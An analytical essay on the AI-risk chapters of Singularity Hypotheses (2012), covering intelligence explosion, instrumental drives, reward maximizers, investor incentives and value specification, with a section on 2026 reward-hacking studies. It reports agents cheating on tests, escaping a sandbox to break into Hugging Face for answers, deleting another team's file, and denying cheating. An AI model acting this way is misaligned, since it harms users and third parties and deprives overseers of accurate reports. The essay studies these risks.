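# The chapters on AI risk and machine ethics in Singularity Hypotheses (2012)

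## The book, and its argument that machine minds need not resemble ours

*Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment* is a collection of essays on the technological singularity, the idea that accelerating technology will soon change human civilization abruptly and radically. Springer published it in April 2013, with a copyright date of 2012. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, edited it with three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart.

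Writers on the singularity disagreed about what would cause it, when it would come and whether it was an event or a period. In the introduction, Eden, Moor and colleagues admit that this casts doubt on whether the notion is coherent. The editors wanted contributors to turn it into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture", and posed fifteen questions to that end, including how evidence might refute the hypothesis and what the necessary and sufficient conditions of an intelligence explosion are. Eden, Søraker and Moor circulated the call for essays under the title *The Singularity Hypothesis*, promising peer review and setting a length of around 7,000 words.

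The book has four parts. Part I argues that superintelligent machines are probable, and Part II covers the dangers they might pose. Part III considers a future in which people instead enhance themselves into something posthuman, and Part IV is mostly by skeptics. Of the nineteen chapters after the introduction, seventeen have at least one short commentary by another writer, often a critic. Some contributors wrote both chapters and commentaries, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has a chapter in Part II and replies to two of the skeptics in Part IV.

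### The premise of an intelligence explosion

The chapters on risk share a premise that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than people could, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called this runaway process of self-improvement an intelligence explosion. The outcome would be a superintelligence, a machine much more capable than the most capable human.

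Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue for this premise in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They see a substantial chance that people will build human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to pursue many kinds of goals in many settings, before 2100. They think there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that it could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it. They do not assume that machines will be conscious or that Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, will continue indefinitely.

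Muehlhauser and Salamon are modest about predicting when AGI will arrive. In their toy model, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias every year, and AGI arrives when it lands heads. By then the coin had landed tails for 56 years, counting from the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956. If the chance of heads were 90 percent each year, the probability of such a run would be 1 in 10^56, and even at 10 percent it would be only 0.3 percent. The run is therefore strong evidence against AGI arriving within the year, but it barely helps to choose between 200 years and two million. They conclude that 90 percent confidence in either direction would be a mistake. Their caution has held up well. They noted that almost no experts at the time expected AGI within five years, but by 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it could come "within the coming years".

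The argument that machines would go from human-level to superhuman intelligence rests on advantages that software would have over brains. A brain has to fit in a skull, while a program can run on a warehouse of hardware. Nerve fibers carry signals at 75 meters per second or less, and neurons fire so slowly that a brain cannot rapidly perform a computation of more than about a hundred sequential steps. The most important advantage may be that software can be copied. Educating a person improves only that person, but if one AI becomes 10 percent better at earning money, its owners can replace all the others with copies of it. Muehlhauser and Salamon add that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to improve itself, one of the instrumental drives (subgoals useful for almost any final goal) that other chapters discuss.

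A footnote, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, explains why the effect could come late and then suddenly. While people still do part of the work of designing AI, their part limits the overall speed. If machines finish their share almost instantly, increasing that share from 50 to 51 percent raises the overall speed from 2 to about 2.04 times the human rate. Increasing it from 98 to 99 percent doubles the speed, from 50 to 100 times the human rate.

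All this makes a feedback loop plausible but doesn't establish how strong it would be, and Muehlhauser and Salamon expressly leave the speed of takeoff aside. They list the "depletion of low-hanging fruit", where each discovery takes more effort than the last, among the things that might slow research on the way to AGI, but they don't ask whether it would also slow a machine doing research on itself. If the difficulty rises faster than the machine's ability, the intelligence explosion will die out.

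Hanson's commentary raises a different objection. He accepts that our descendants may be far more powerful than we are and may hold different values, but thinks this has little to do with AI. He argues that human capacity has grown at an increasing rate and that values change faster when capacity does, so generations whose lives overlap have more to disagree about. He replaces "machines" with "descendants" in a passage from Muehlhauser and Salamon and finds that the worry still applies. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson calls the wish for complete control over successors' values "value totalitarianism" and is wary of the concentration of power it would require, though he allows that it is an option to consider.

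Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered an earlier version of this argument by pointing out that no previous handover between generations threatened the whole species with extinction. But the comparison also depends on how much the descendants have in common with their parents. Children who reject their parents' politics still have human brains and human needs. In their chapter, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox consider whether machines would have anything similar in common with us.

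### The space of possible minds

In "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model", Yampolskiy and Fox try to correct anthropomorphic bias, the tendency to assume that non-human things have minds like ours. People have long seen minds in animals, rivers and planets, and now do so in machines that do not yet exist.

Yampolskiy and Fox begin their argument by equating intelligence with optimization power, the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide range of environments. If they had defined intelligence by the human example, intelligent machines would have human traits by definition. The computer scientist Shane Legg had already turned the idea of optimization power into a measure that makes no reference to consciousness, emotion, language or a body. In his measure, an agent receives observations and a numerical reward from its environment and sends back actions.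 Its score is the sum of the rewards it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight.

On this view, an agent is a rule that takes the history of its observations and actions and returns the next action. There are infinitely many such rules, and the human ones make up a tiny fraction. Yampolskiy and Fox give examples of other possible minds. A creature with a small brain in each segment of its body might have a separate awareness for each one. A mind might control several bodies, or none. Several minds might link up far more closely than human language permits.

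They also cite Legg's result that for any computable agent there are others it can never learn to predict, and infer that some possible minds would be beyond any human's understanding. This inference seems a little hasty. An agent can be unpredictable simply because it is complex, and still have familiar aims. Yudkowsky notes in his chapter that a weaker chess player cannot foresee a stronger opponent's moves but knows that the opponent is trying to win.

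Yampolskiy and Fox then ask how far above us a mind could be. Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, they put the human brain at about 10^11 operations per second. For the ceiling, they use the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation of what the laws of physics allow a one-kilogram, one-liter computer, which is 10^50 operations per second, or 10^39 times the figure for the brain. They concede that this ceiling is almost certainly too high, since it assumes an exploding computer, and that ability takes more than speed. Estimates of the brain's capacity also vary widely, but even if Moravec's figure were a million times too low, the gap would still be a factor of 10^33. So physics allows computers far faster than the human brain. The comparison doesn't show whether engineers can build them, or whether intelligence rises in step with operations per second. It also doesn't support the chapter's main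 thesis, because a very fast machine could still think like a person.

The distinction between a mind's architecture (how it works) and its goals (what it pursues) matters more for that thesis. The two are closely linked in people, but Yampolskiy and Fox regard this as an accident of our history. In general, one architecture can serve many goals, and different architectures can serve the same goal.

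Yampolskiy and Fox trace the design of the human mind to evolution. Sexual reproduction works only if genomes stay similar across a species, so all human minds share one basic design. Our thinking centers on our bodies, so much that we speak of "wading through" a difficult book. Our biases come from working with scarce computing resources. The endowment effect, for example, leads investors to overvalue what they already own and hold on to it too long, while trading software easily avoids this bias. They allow that a machine near the human level might need shortcuts like ours, but a superintelligence with enough memory and computing power would not.

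We care about status, survival and morality because caring about them helped our ancestors reproduce. We also revise our values, as when someone who kept promises for personal advantage comes to believe that keeping them is right in itself. Yampolskiy and Fox expect a powerful machine to resist such changes, since a machine with new goals would no longer pursue the old ones. It also would not need people as partners, because cooperation is useful among rough equals, and a superintelligence would have few equals unless others developed alongside it.

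They offer three examples to show that optimization does not require anything like a human mind. Evolution has produced organisms that no engineer can match, without foresight or a model of what it is doing. Markets allocate goods better than central planners, though no single participant has the overall outcome in view. AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter devised, has no body and no values of its own. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favors the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

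The examples are not equally strong evidence. Evolution and markets are real, but neither has general intelligence, as Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledge, and markets have human minds as components. AIXI is fully general, but no computer can run it. (Scaled-down approximations have learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man.) It also treats its own survival as guaranteed, which is not true of any physical machine. The larger problem is that AIXI has unlimited computation. If human shortcuts and biases come from limited computation, AIXI cannot show which of them a real machine would lack.

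### From possible minds to likely ones

Even if human minds occupy only a small part of a vast space of possible minds, the machine minds people build will not necessarily be very different from ours. Engineers start from what they know, work with human data, and want products that people can use, so their designs are not a random sample of that space.

Yampolskiy and Fox mostly respect the distinction. They state that we cannot assume a machine mind will have any given human trait, and they expect the first machines near the human level to have goals chosen to serve us, perhaps with an architecture partly modeled on ours. The editors go further in their summary, writing that if the chapter is right, superintelligent minds will likely be scarcely recognizable to us. That conclusion needs a premise about how people will choose designs, which we cannot infer from the size of the space of possible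 minds.

A machine mind can differ from ours without being hostile. Yampolskiy and Fox remark that machines built to serve others might show "a quite inhuman altruism", because a machine need not value its own survival or wealth for their own sake. They take little comfort in this, since a machine that pursued one human purpose at the expense of all others would still behave in deeply alien ways.

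Yudkowsky, a researcher at the same institute as Muehlhauser and Salamon, deals with the missing premise more directly in "Friendly Artificial Intelligence". Much of the chapter explains why anthropomorphism is so hard to avoid. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so we evolved to predict minds by putting ourselves in their place. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects professed that God can attend to many things at once but, when retelling stories about God, described him doing one thing at a time. Other subjects read the same stories with God replaced by a computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth, and they made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

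Yudkowsky also names the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it will fill the future with them only if it wants to. Pessimists who expect AI to wipe us out because it could, and optimists who expect it to cure our diseases for the same reason, both make this mistake. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers can make chips that multiply reliably because they stick to designs they understand. Yudkowsky therefore urges readers to stop asking what "AIs" will want and work out how to build a particular system whose good effects they can vouch for, which he calls Friendly AI. He warns that its makers could fail by choosing the wrong target or by building something that doesn't work as they believe. His example of the second failure is an army neural network that seemed to recognize camouflaged tanks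 but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, a story he admits may be apocryphal.

The philosopher Colin Allen says in his commentary that nobody could fault this advice, but that it is about as useful as a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He had been hearing the tank story for over 25 years. Yudkowsky cites nothing later than 2004, and when he asks readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine, he doesn't explain how anyone would get there. Allen considers this the main defect, because the risks depend on the route. A superintelligence that grew out of self-driving cars might endanger us differently from one that grew out of military robots. The complaint seems fair, given that the editors had asked for falsifiable conjectures. It also applies to Yampolskiy and Fox, whose chapter has no commentary.

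### Models that learn from human writing

Allen's examples also do not include the route that developers took, which was to train a large language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Yampolskiy and Fox did list some machines that would resemble us because they derive from us, but they listed only augmented brains, uploaded persons and emulations of whole brains, not machines that learn from what people have written.

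Researchers at the AI company Anthropic think this origin matters a great deal. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. AI assistants often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, though nobody explicitly trained them to. Marks and colleagues explain this as the behavior of a human-like character. They recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about AI psychology, nearly the opposite of what Yampolskiy and Fox advised.

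By contrast, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later phase of training moves models away from human behavior. If so, a human starting point does not guarantee a human result, and further training might make models even less human-like. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) discusses the possibility that the underlying model is an agent that merely playacts the Assistant, with a psychology that could be "alien or inscrutable". This is a hypothesis, put forward partly to test how much the persona account leaves out. Good evidence for it would matter more than any amount of friendly conversation, because both accounts predict that the model will play the Assistant convincingly.

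The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Image classifiers can be outwardly familiar without being inwardly familiar. They label most pictures as people would, yet a change too small for the eye to notice can make them fail absurdly. Later experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, although critics had taken the failures as proof that they understood nothing. A chatbot may likewise talk like a person but work like nothing we know. Yampolskiy and Fox described roughly this situation when they separated architecture from goals, except that they did not expect the human part to come from human writing.

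Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a stronger objection to another part of the chapter. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg's, but they argue that no one can reduce it to a single quantity without arbitrary choices about which goals and environments count, and by how much. Legg makes such a choice by giving simple environments more weight in his sum. If they are right, "above human level" has no single meaning, and Yampolskiy and Fox's picture of a long ladder of intelligence with us on a low rung is misleading. They expect machines to keep combining superhuman strengths with odd gaps as long as their architecture differs from ours.

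Yampolskiy has since partly changed his position. In 2012 he and Fox called humans "the first general intelligence on earth", but in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) he argues that humans are not general intelligences and are competent only in the domains evolution equipped us for. One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun: if a surgeon scrambled the million fibers of an infant's optic nerve in a fixed random order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, although no information would have been lost. Yampolskiy notes that a machine can be dangerous without being general if it surpasses people in a few strategic domains, so gaps in its abilities are not very reassuring.

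## How the pursuit of reward or profit could endanger people

A machine unlike us would be dangerous only if it had some reason to act against us. Itamar Arel, a computer engineer at the University of Tennessee, argues that a common training method could give it one. Steve Omohundro, of the company Self-Aware Systems, argues that pursuing almost any goal could do so. The economist James Miller looks instead at the firms that would build the machines and what their investors want.

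### Arel's dissatisfied machine

In "The Threat of a Reward-Driven Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence", Arel proposes building AGI from two parts. The first is a deep learning system that turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a compact description of the machine's situation. It does this in layers, each of which picks out regularities in the output of the layer below. The second part uses this description to choose an action. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward, a numerical score. Arel thinks the brain works in a similar way, and cites evidence that dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward.

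Reinforcement learners usually discount future rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. Arel objects that events in the distant future then have almost no influence on what the machine does now. He prefers a machine that maximizes the sum of its surprises, r_k − ρ_k, where r_k is the reward at step k and ρ_k is a running expectation:

ρ_k = (1 − α)ρ_(k−1) + αr_k

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the expectation follows the actual reward. Once a machine of this kind regularly receives a high reward, that reward becomes the norm and, in Arel's words, "no longer yields the same level of satisfaction". He concludes that the striving for more is unbounded, and that such machines "will inevitably pose a danger to humanity".

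The equations don't show that the striving is unbounded. Suppose α is 0.1, the machine starts out expecting nothing, and its reward then rises to 10 for good. After one step the expectation is 1, so the surprise is 9. The next surprises are 8.1, 7.29 and so on, each nine-tenths of the one before, and the endless series adds up to 90. Arel doesn't calculate this total, but a general formula for it follows from his definitions. Rearranging the equation for ρ_k gives

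r_k − ρ_k = ((1 − α)/α)(ρ_k − ρ_(k−1))

so every surprise is a fixed multiple of the latest rise in expectation. In the sum, all the intermediate expectations cancel. What remains is (1 − α)/α times the total rise in expectation, which in the example is 9 × 10 = 90. If the reward can never exceed 10, a machine that starts from zero can never collect more than 90, however clever it is and however long it runs. The total is unlimited only if the reward is.

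The machine could still be dangerous with a ceiling. It would have a motive to reach the ceiling, and once there, it would have a motive to stay, because a permanent fall back to zero would bring surprises totaling −90. It might go to great lengths to make such a fall less likely.

The next step in Arel's argument is weaker. He says the machine may come to see people as "hurdles in its path of self-improvement" but doesn't explain why they would be in its way. He adds that people would fear the machine and call for its elimination.

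### Omohundro's chess robot

In "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good", Omohundro explains the danger by imagining a robot whose only goal is to win many chess games against good opponents. That goal leads to other aims that nobody gave it. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If its owner makes it play checkers as well, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to resist. Better algorithms, more computers and more money would all help it win, so it has reasons to rewrite its own code, break into other people's machines and rob people at ATMs.

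A rational agent, in Omohundro's sense, chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Almost every goal takes some space, time, matter or energy to achieve, and extra resources can't leave the agent worse off, since it can always leave them unused. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reasons to adopt the same subgoals, called instrumental drives. Omohundro's main examples are protecting oneself and one's goals, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. An agent doesn't have to obey a drive, but it will achieve its goals less well if it doesn't.

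This fills the gap in Arel's argument. People use resources and can switch machines off, so they could obstruct a reward maximizer as much as they could obstruct a chess robot, even if the reward had an upper limit.

The drives do not always lead to violence, though. Omohundro expects an agent to trade, manipulate, steal or dominate depending on how strong the other side is, and to seek peace if it doubts it could win. It would even sacrifice itself for another machine that served the same goal better. The danger is therefore greatest if one machine is far stronger than everyone else.

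In their commentary, Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach accuse Omohundro of the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for assuming that a machine will do something because it can. The charge is not quite fair, because Omohundro does give the robot a motive. They make a stronger objection when they doubt that robbery would maximize the robot's expected utility. A robot that robs people at ATMs will soon have the police after it, and might win more games by obeying the law.

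Allen and Wallach also dispute Omohundro's reasons for expecting machines to be rational. Omohundro argues that an irrational agent will accept bets that are bound to lose it resources. Others can exploit this, so natural selection gradually removes the irrationality, and a machine able to redesign itself would remove it deliberately. Allen and Wallach call the evolutionary claim untestable. They point out that squirrels still run into roads, that even bacteria cooperate, and that simple rules of thumb may serve an animal better than laborious optimization. These are good points against the idea that evolution tends toward selfish calculation, but the chess robot needs much less than perfect rationality. It only has to plan well enough to recognize that it can't win games if it is unplugged.

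### Ways to restrain such a machine

Omohundro believes that forbidding bad behavior case by case would not work. If designers give the robot an aversion to coming within ten feet of an ATM, it can rob people just beyond that distance. If they teach it that stealing is wrong, it may find a way of taking money that does not count as stealing. If they forbid it to use force, it may hire someone else to use force.

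Omohundro would begin with limited systems that can run only on specified hardware, for a fixed time and with a fixed amount of energy. Engineers would prove mathematically that such a system stays within its limits, apart from a small probability of failure (a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory). If anything unexpected happened, the system would turn itself off. People would then use these systems to help design more powerful ones, a plan he calls "Safe-AI Scaffolding". He concedes that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the hardware, and that a machine whose goals conflict with its limits would search for ways the hardware differs from the model. He therefore wants machines that also value obeying the limits, but admits that it is harder to prove anything about such machines.

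Arel proposes two remedies. The first is education, mostly teaching people about AGI so that they fear it less. This might reduce people's hostility toward the machine, but not the machine's hostility toward people. The second is to cap the machine's capacity by limiting its computing power, its memory, the size of its network and the complexity of the part that chooses actions. Arel acknowledges that nobody knows how much capacity would produce a given level of intelligence and no more, and that some governments and large organizations would ignore a ban.

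In "Can't we just talk?", a commentary on Arel, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport says he thinks Arel overlooks a simpler option, which is to talk to the machine. He accepts the mathematics for the sake of argument but points out that people also try to maximize their wellbeing and are sometimes dangerous, and that they have developed ways of restraining one another. He adds that a machine with truly general intelligence would have to understand language and reason consciously, so we could negotiate with it and would not need to limit its capacity.

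Arel would have to explain why methods that work on reward-seeking people must fail on reward-seeking machines, and "inevitable" looks too strong. But Rapaport assumes that an agent able to negotiate would have a reason to keep its side of the bargain. People usually have one, because others can punish them and most of them care somewhat about other people. A much stronger machine might have neither reason, and it could also use language to mislead.

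Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm doubt that a pure reward maximizer would get that far. In a footnote to "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", they write that such an agent might hijack its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. They add that it might never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. They therefore discuss machines that value states of the world instead. Arel says little about how his machine would represent itself. The footnote doesn't rule out a reward maximizer that learns a model of itself, as Arel's might if its perception system observed the machine's own hardware. And a machine that had seized control of its reward signal would still have a reason to stop anyone from taking it back.

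### Models that cheat for reward

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, and one result is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents reward hack on ordinary tasks, with each result averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which a user asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

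Cheating rates varied widely across the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Differences this large would be hard to explain if reward-based training inevitably led to bad behavior.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating in cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. All five models cheated without being prompted to. The Chinese article *Latest Safety Assessment Report* (Qiezi, 2026) gives rates from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI used another language model to detect the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

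Some of this behavior resembled Omohundro's chess robot. The models searched the internet for solutions and attacked systems that were not their targets, including the environment they were running in. In one test that a faulty setup had made impossible, Qiezi recounts, the model kept trying and ran code that contacted outside internet services until it set off a security alert. In *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors*, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports a more serious case from the same month. A group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Breaking into someone else's computers to do better at a test is close to what Omohundro predicted, although it doesn't show that the agents cared about their own survival.

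The findings also raise a problem for Rapaport, because talking to a machine helps only if what it says is a reliable guide to what it does. These models use language fluently, yet *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. The Decoder also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway.

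None of this shows that the models are reward maximizers of the kind Arel describes. A model normally receives no reward during a test, so it may be repeating habits that earned reward in training. AISI cautions that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive, and says that its frequency depends heavily on training methods. Such habits may still spread to other behavior. InternetUA also mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. AISI warns that more capable models could do more harm and be harder to catch, so the risk could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant.

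### Investors who can ignore the end of the world

Because training methods make so much difference, the incentives of the companies choosing them matter. In "Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity", Miller describes three possible outcomes for a firm trying to build AGI. It may fail, and its investors lose money. It may achieve "riches", a profitable AGI in a world where money still has value. Or it may cause a "foom", an intelligence explosion that destroys the value of money, either because everyone is dead or because nothing is scarce any more.

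A small investor choosing between the firm's shares and a government bond does better with the shares if the firm achieves riches and with the bond if it fails. After a foom both are worthless, and a small investor can't make a foom more or less likely. A self-interested investor should therefore ignore the possibility of a foom and consider only whether the firm will achieve riches or fail.

Miller compares two hypothetical research paths. One has a 50 percent chance of failure and a 50 percent chance of riches. The other has a 1 percent chance of failure, a 1 percent chance of riches and a 98 percent chance of foom. If money keeps its value, the chance of riches is 50 percent on both paths, so investors should find them equally attractive. The firm can even gain by replacing failure with catastrophe. If the first path instead had a 50 percent chance of riches, a 10 percent chance of failure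 and a 40 percent chance of foom, the chance of riches when money keeps its value would rise from 50 to 83 percent.

Miller argues that a firm might even find it easier to raise money if its design were incompatible with known methods for making AGI friendly. Suppose a firm able to build AGI can choose between making its investors rich and setting off a foom that would create a utopia. Everyone, including the shareholders, would prefer the utopia, so investors would expect the firm to choose it and their shares to become worthless. If the foom would kill everyone, investors could trust the firm to make them rich instead.

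He anticipates the objection that people would care about even a tiny chance of affecting such an outcome. He replies that many people who believe in a coming singularity, himself included, still spend money on vacations and candy instead of donating it to help bring about a good one. But the argument depends on small investors having most of the influence. Founders, large shareholders and employees can also affect what a firm does, and they would die with everyone else.

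In his commentary, Robin Hanson accepts the logic but calls the assumptions extreme and unlikely. In Miller's scenario, a firm develops an entire system at once instead of improving an earlier version or supplying one part, and succeeds so quickly that nobody can react and the world is "remade overnight". Hanson would rather have read about market failures in less extreme circumstances. He also expects private firms to take on such projects more often than public ones. Controlling shareholders manage 83.2 percent of private firms, and would probably take account of scenarios in which money loses its value.

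The objection to a sudden takeover seems right about the industry so far, since companies release models one after another and rivals have time to respond. The point about ownership is only partly reassuring. Anthropic reached the front of the field as a private company, but by September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A controlling shareholder also has a reason to consider his own death, but not necessarily to give full weight to other people's deaths.

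### Competition and the six-week delay

Another part of Miller's argument applies even without a single dominant firm. In it, several people are each about to summon a genie. A genie with too little power is useless, one with too much destroys the world, and nobody knows how much is safe. If genies are naturally strong, someone else will probably destroy the world whatever any one person does. Each person's choice matters mainly if genies are naturally weak, so each has reason to act as if they are and give their own genie more power. The others reason the same way, which makes them more dangerous and gives each person even more reason to take risks.

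The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a firm thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to push out of control. If it is easy, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will destroy the world, and if it is hard, no rival will. The world then survives the rivals in 55 of 100 cases, and AGI is hard to push out of control in 50 of those. The firm should therefore act as if it were 91 percent sure that AGI is hard to push out of control, though it has learned nothing new about the technology.

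Miller allows that firms have less to gain from taking a risk if several of them succeed, because each then earns less. This restraint disappears in a military race, because it would be terrible to be the only side without a working AGI.

Company leaders now describe the problem in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". By November he had announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling this delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei adds that no safety incident had prompted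 it.

This is some evidence against the bleakest reading of Miller, in which nobody with influence over a firm cares about a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. Employees seem to have some influence. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw earlier training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result.

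But the delay is short, and outsiders can't easily tell what Anthropic gave up for it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs. Fortune describes companies as competing to look safe without slowing down so much that they lose customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that to lead by example, Anthropic must also stay near the front, which encourages others to race.

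Amodei rejects stopping AI development entirely as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Another commenter defended this position with a calculation much like Miller's. If a company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it moves quickly, and only 60 percent when someone else does, it would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Several companies could each believe this about themselves and all keep going.

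A rule that bound every developer would change the calculation, and Amodei proposes legislation that includes limits on speed. Miller expected governments to fail at this. He thought that powerful countries would not want to hold back their own research and would cooperate no better than they had on greenhouse gases, and that small groups of programmers could work in secret. Secret work is less of a worry while the most capable models need large, expensive computing facilities, which are easier for governments to find than a few programmers.

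## Why human values are hard to write into a machine

A law that slowed every developer down would give people more time, but somebody would still have to decide what a superintelligent machine should value. In "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", Muehlhauser and Helm argue that nobody yet knows how to specify this. Their subject is machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act on moral principles or values. They call a superintelligence a "superoptimizer" because people associate intelligence with traits like honesty and modesty, and a machine could lack these traits and still be very good at achieving its goals.

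### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in 50 years to demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. If the reader has none ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told, for example polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

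The genie has two important properties. Its superpower lets it reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody expects. Its literalness means that it recognizes only precise instructions and has no common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm think a superoptimizer would have both properties, and they consider what it would do if given each of several moral theories.

A machine built to maximize pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. Neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, but a goal based on that definition would let the machine rewire people to feel maximum pleasure while lying motionless on the ground. If the definition covered any reward signal, a program that pushed a number as high as it could go would count. Such a program may feel nothing, so that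 goal would be badly specified. The tiny minds reveal a problem with the theory that only pleasure matters. Under that theory, creating them would be good if they really felt pleasure, but most people dislike the idea, which suggests that they value other things too.

The theory is also at fault if the goal is to minimize human suffering. The machine could achieve that goal by painlessly killing everyone, and a better definition of suffering would not rule this out.

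For a machine that had to satisfy people's desires, changing the desires might be easier than changing the world. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and one person's wishes can conflict with another's. The machine could solve both problems by making everyone want only to lie on the ground. This would mostly be a mistake in how the goal was specified, because the designers could tell the machine to count only the desires people had before it intervened. But then the inconsistencies and conflicts would return, and the future would depend on whatever people happened to want on one day.

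Fixed rules, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, may conflict or fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule against harming people gives no guidance when every action, including doing nothing, harms someone. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that if the rules are separate from the machine's goals, the machine would treat them as obstacles, however well they were worded, and might delete them from its code or build another machine without them. If the rules are part of its goals, the designers have to define "harm" and "human" exactly, which is about as hard as defining pleasure.

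The last option is to let the machine learn moral principles from examples. Any set of examples is consistent with many principles, so the examples don't specify which one the machine should learn. It might learn a pattern that fits them only by coincidence, and a superoptimizer would create situations unlike any it had learned from. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the problem with the same story Yudkowsky uses, about a tank-recognizing network, but without his warning that it may be apocryphal.

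The story probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of its origins. Versions differ on almost every detail, including whether the network had detected clouds, shadows or differently developed film. The likely source is a talk in the early 1960s, where Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that a network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The underlying problem does exist, and researchers have deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but according to the investigation it is less common than the story implies.

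Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they can't show every moral theory would fail, and they invite readers to try others, including virtue ethics and contract theories. They also judge theories by a very demanding test, which is what would happen if an unstoppable machine enforced the theory forever. Philosophers mostly wrote for people of ordinary power, who can notice a bad result and stop. A theory that leads to disaster under this test might still be good enough for a machine that people can correct.

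### Do people know what they value?

Muehlhauser and Helm use psychology to argue that people don't know their own values very well. If they are right, the failures may not be only a matter of philosophers not having found the right words.

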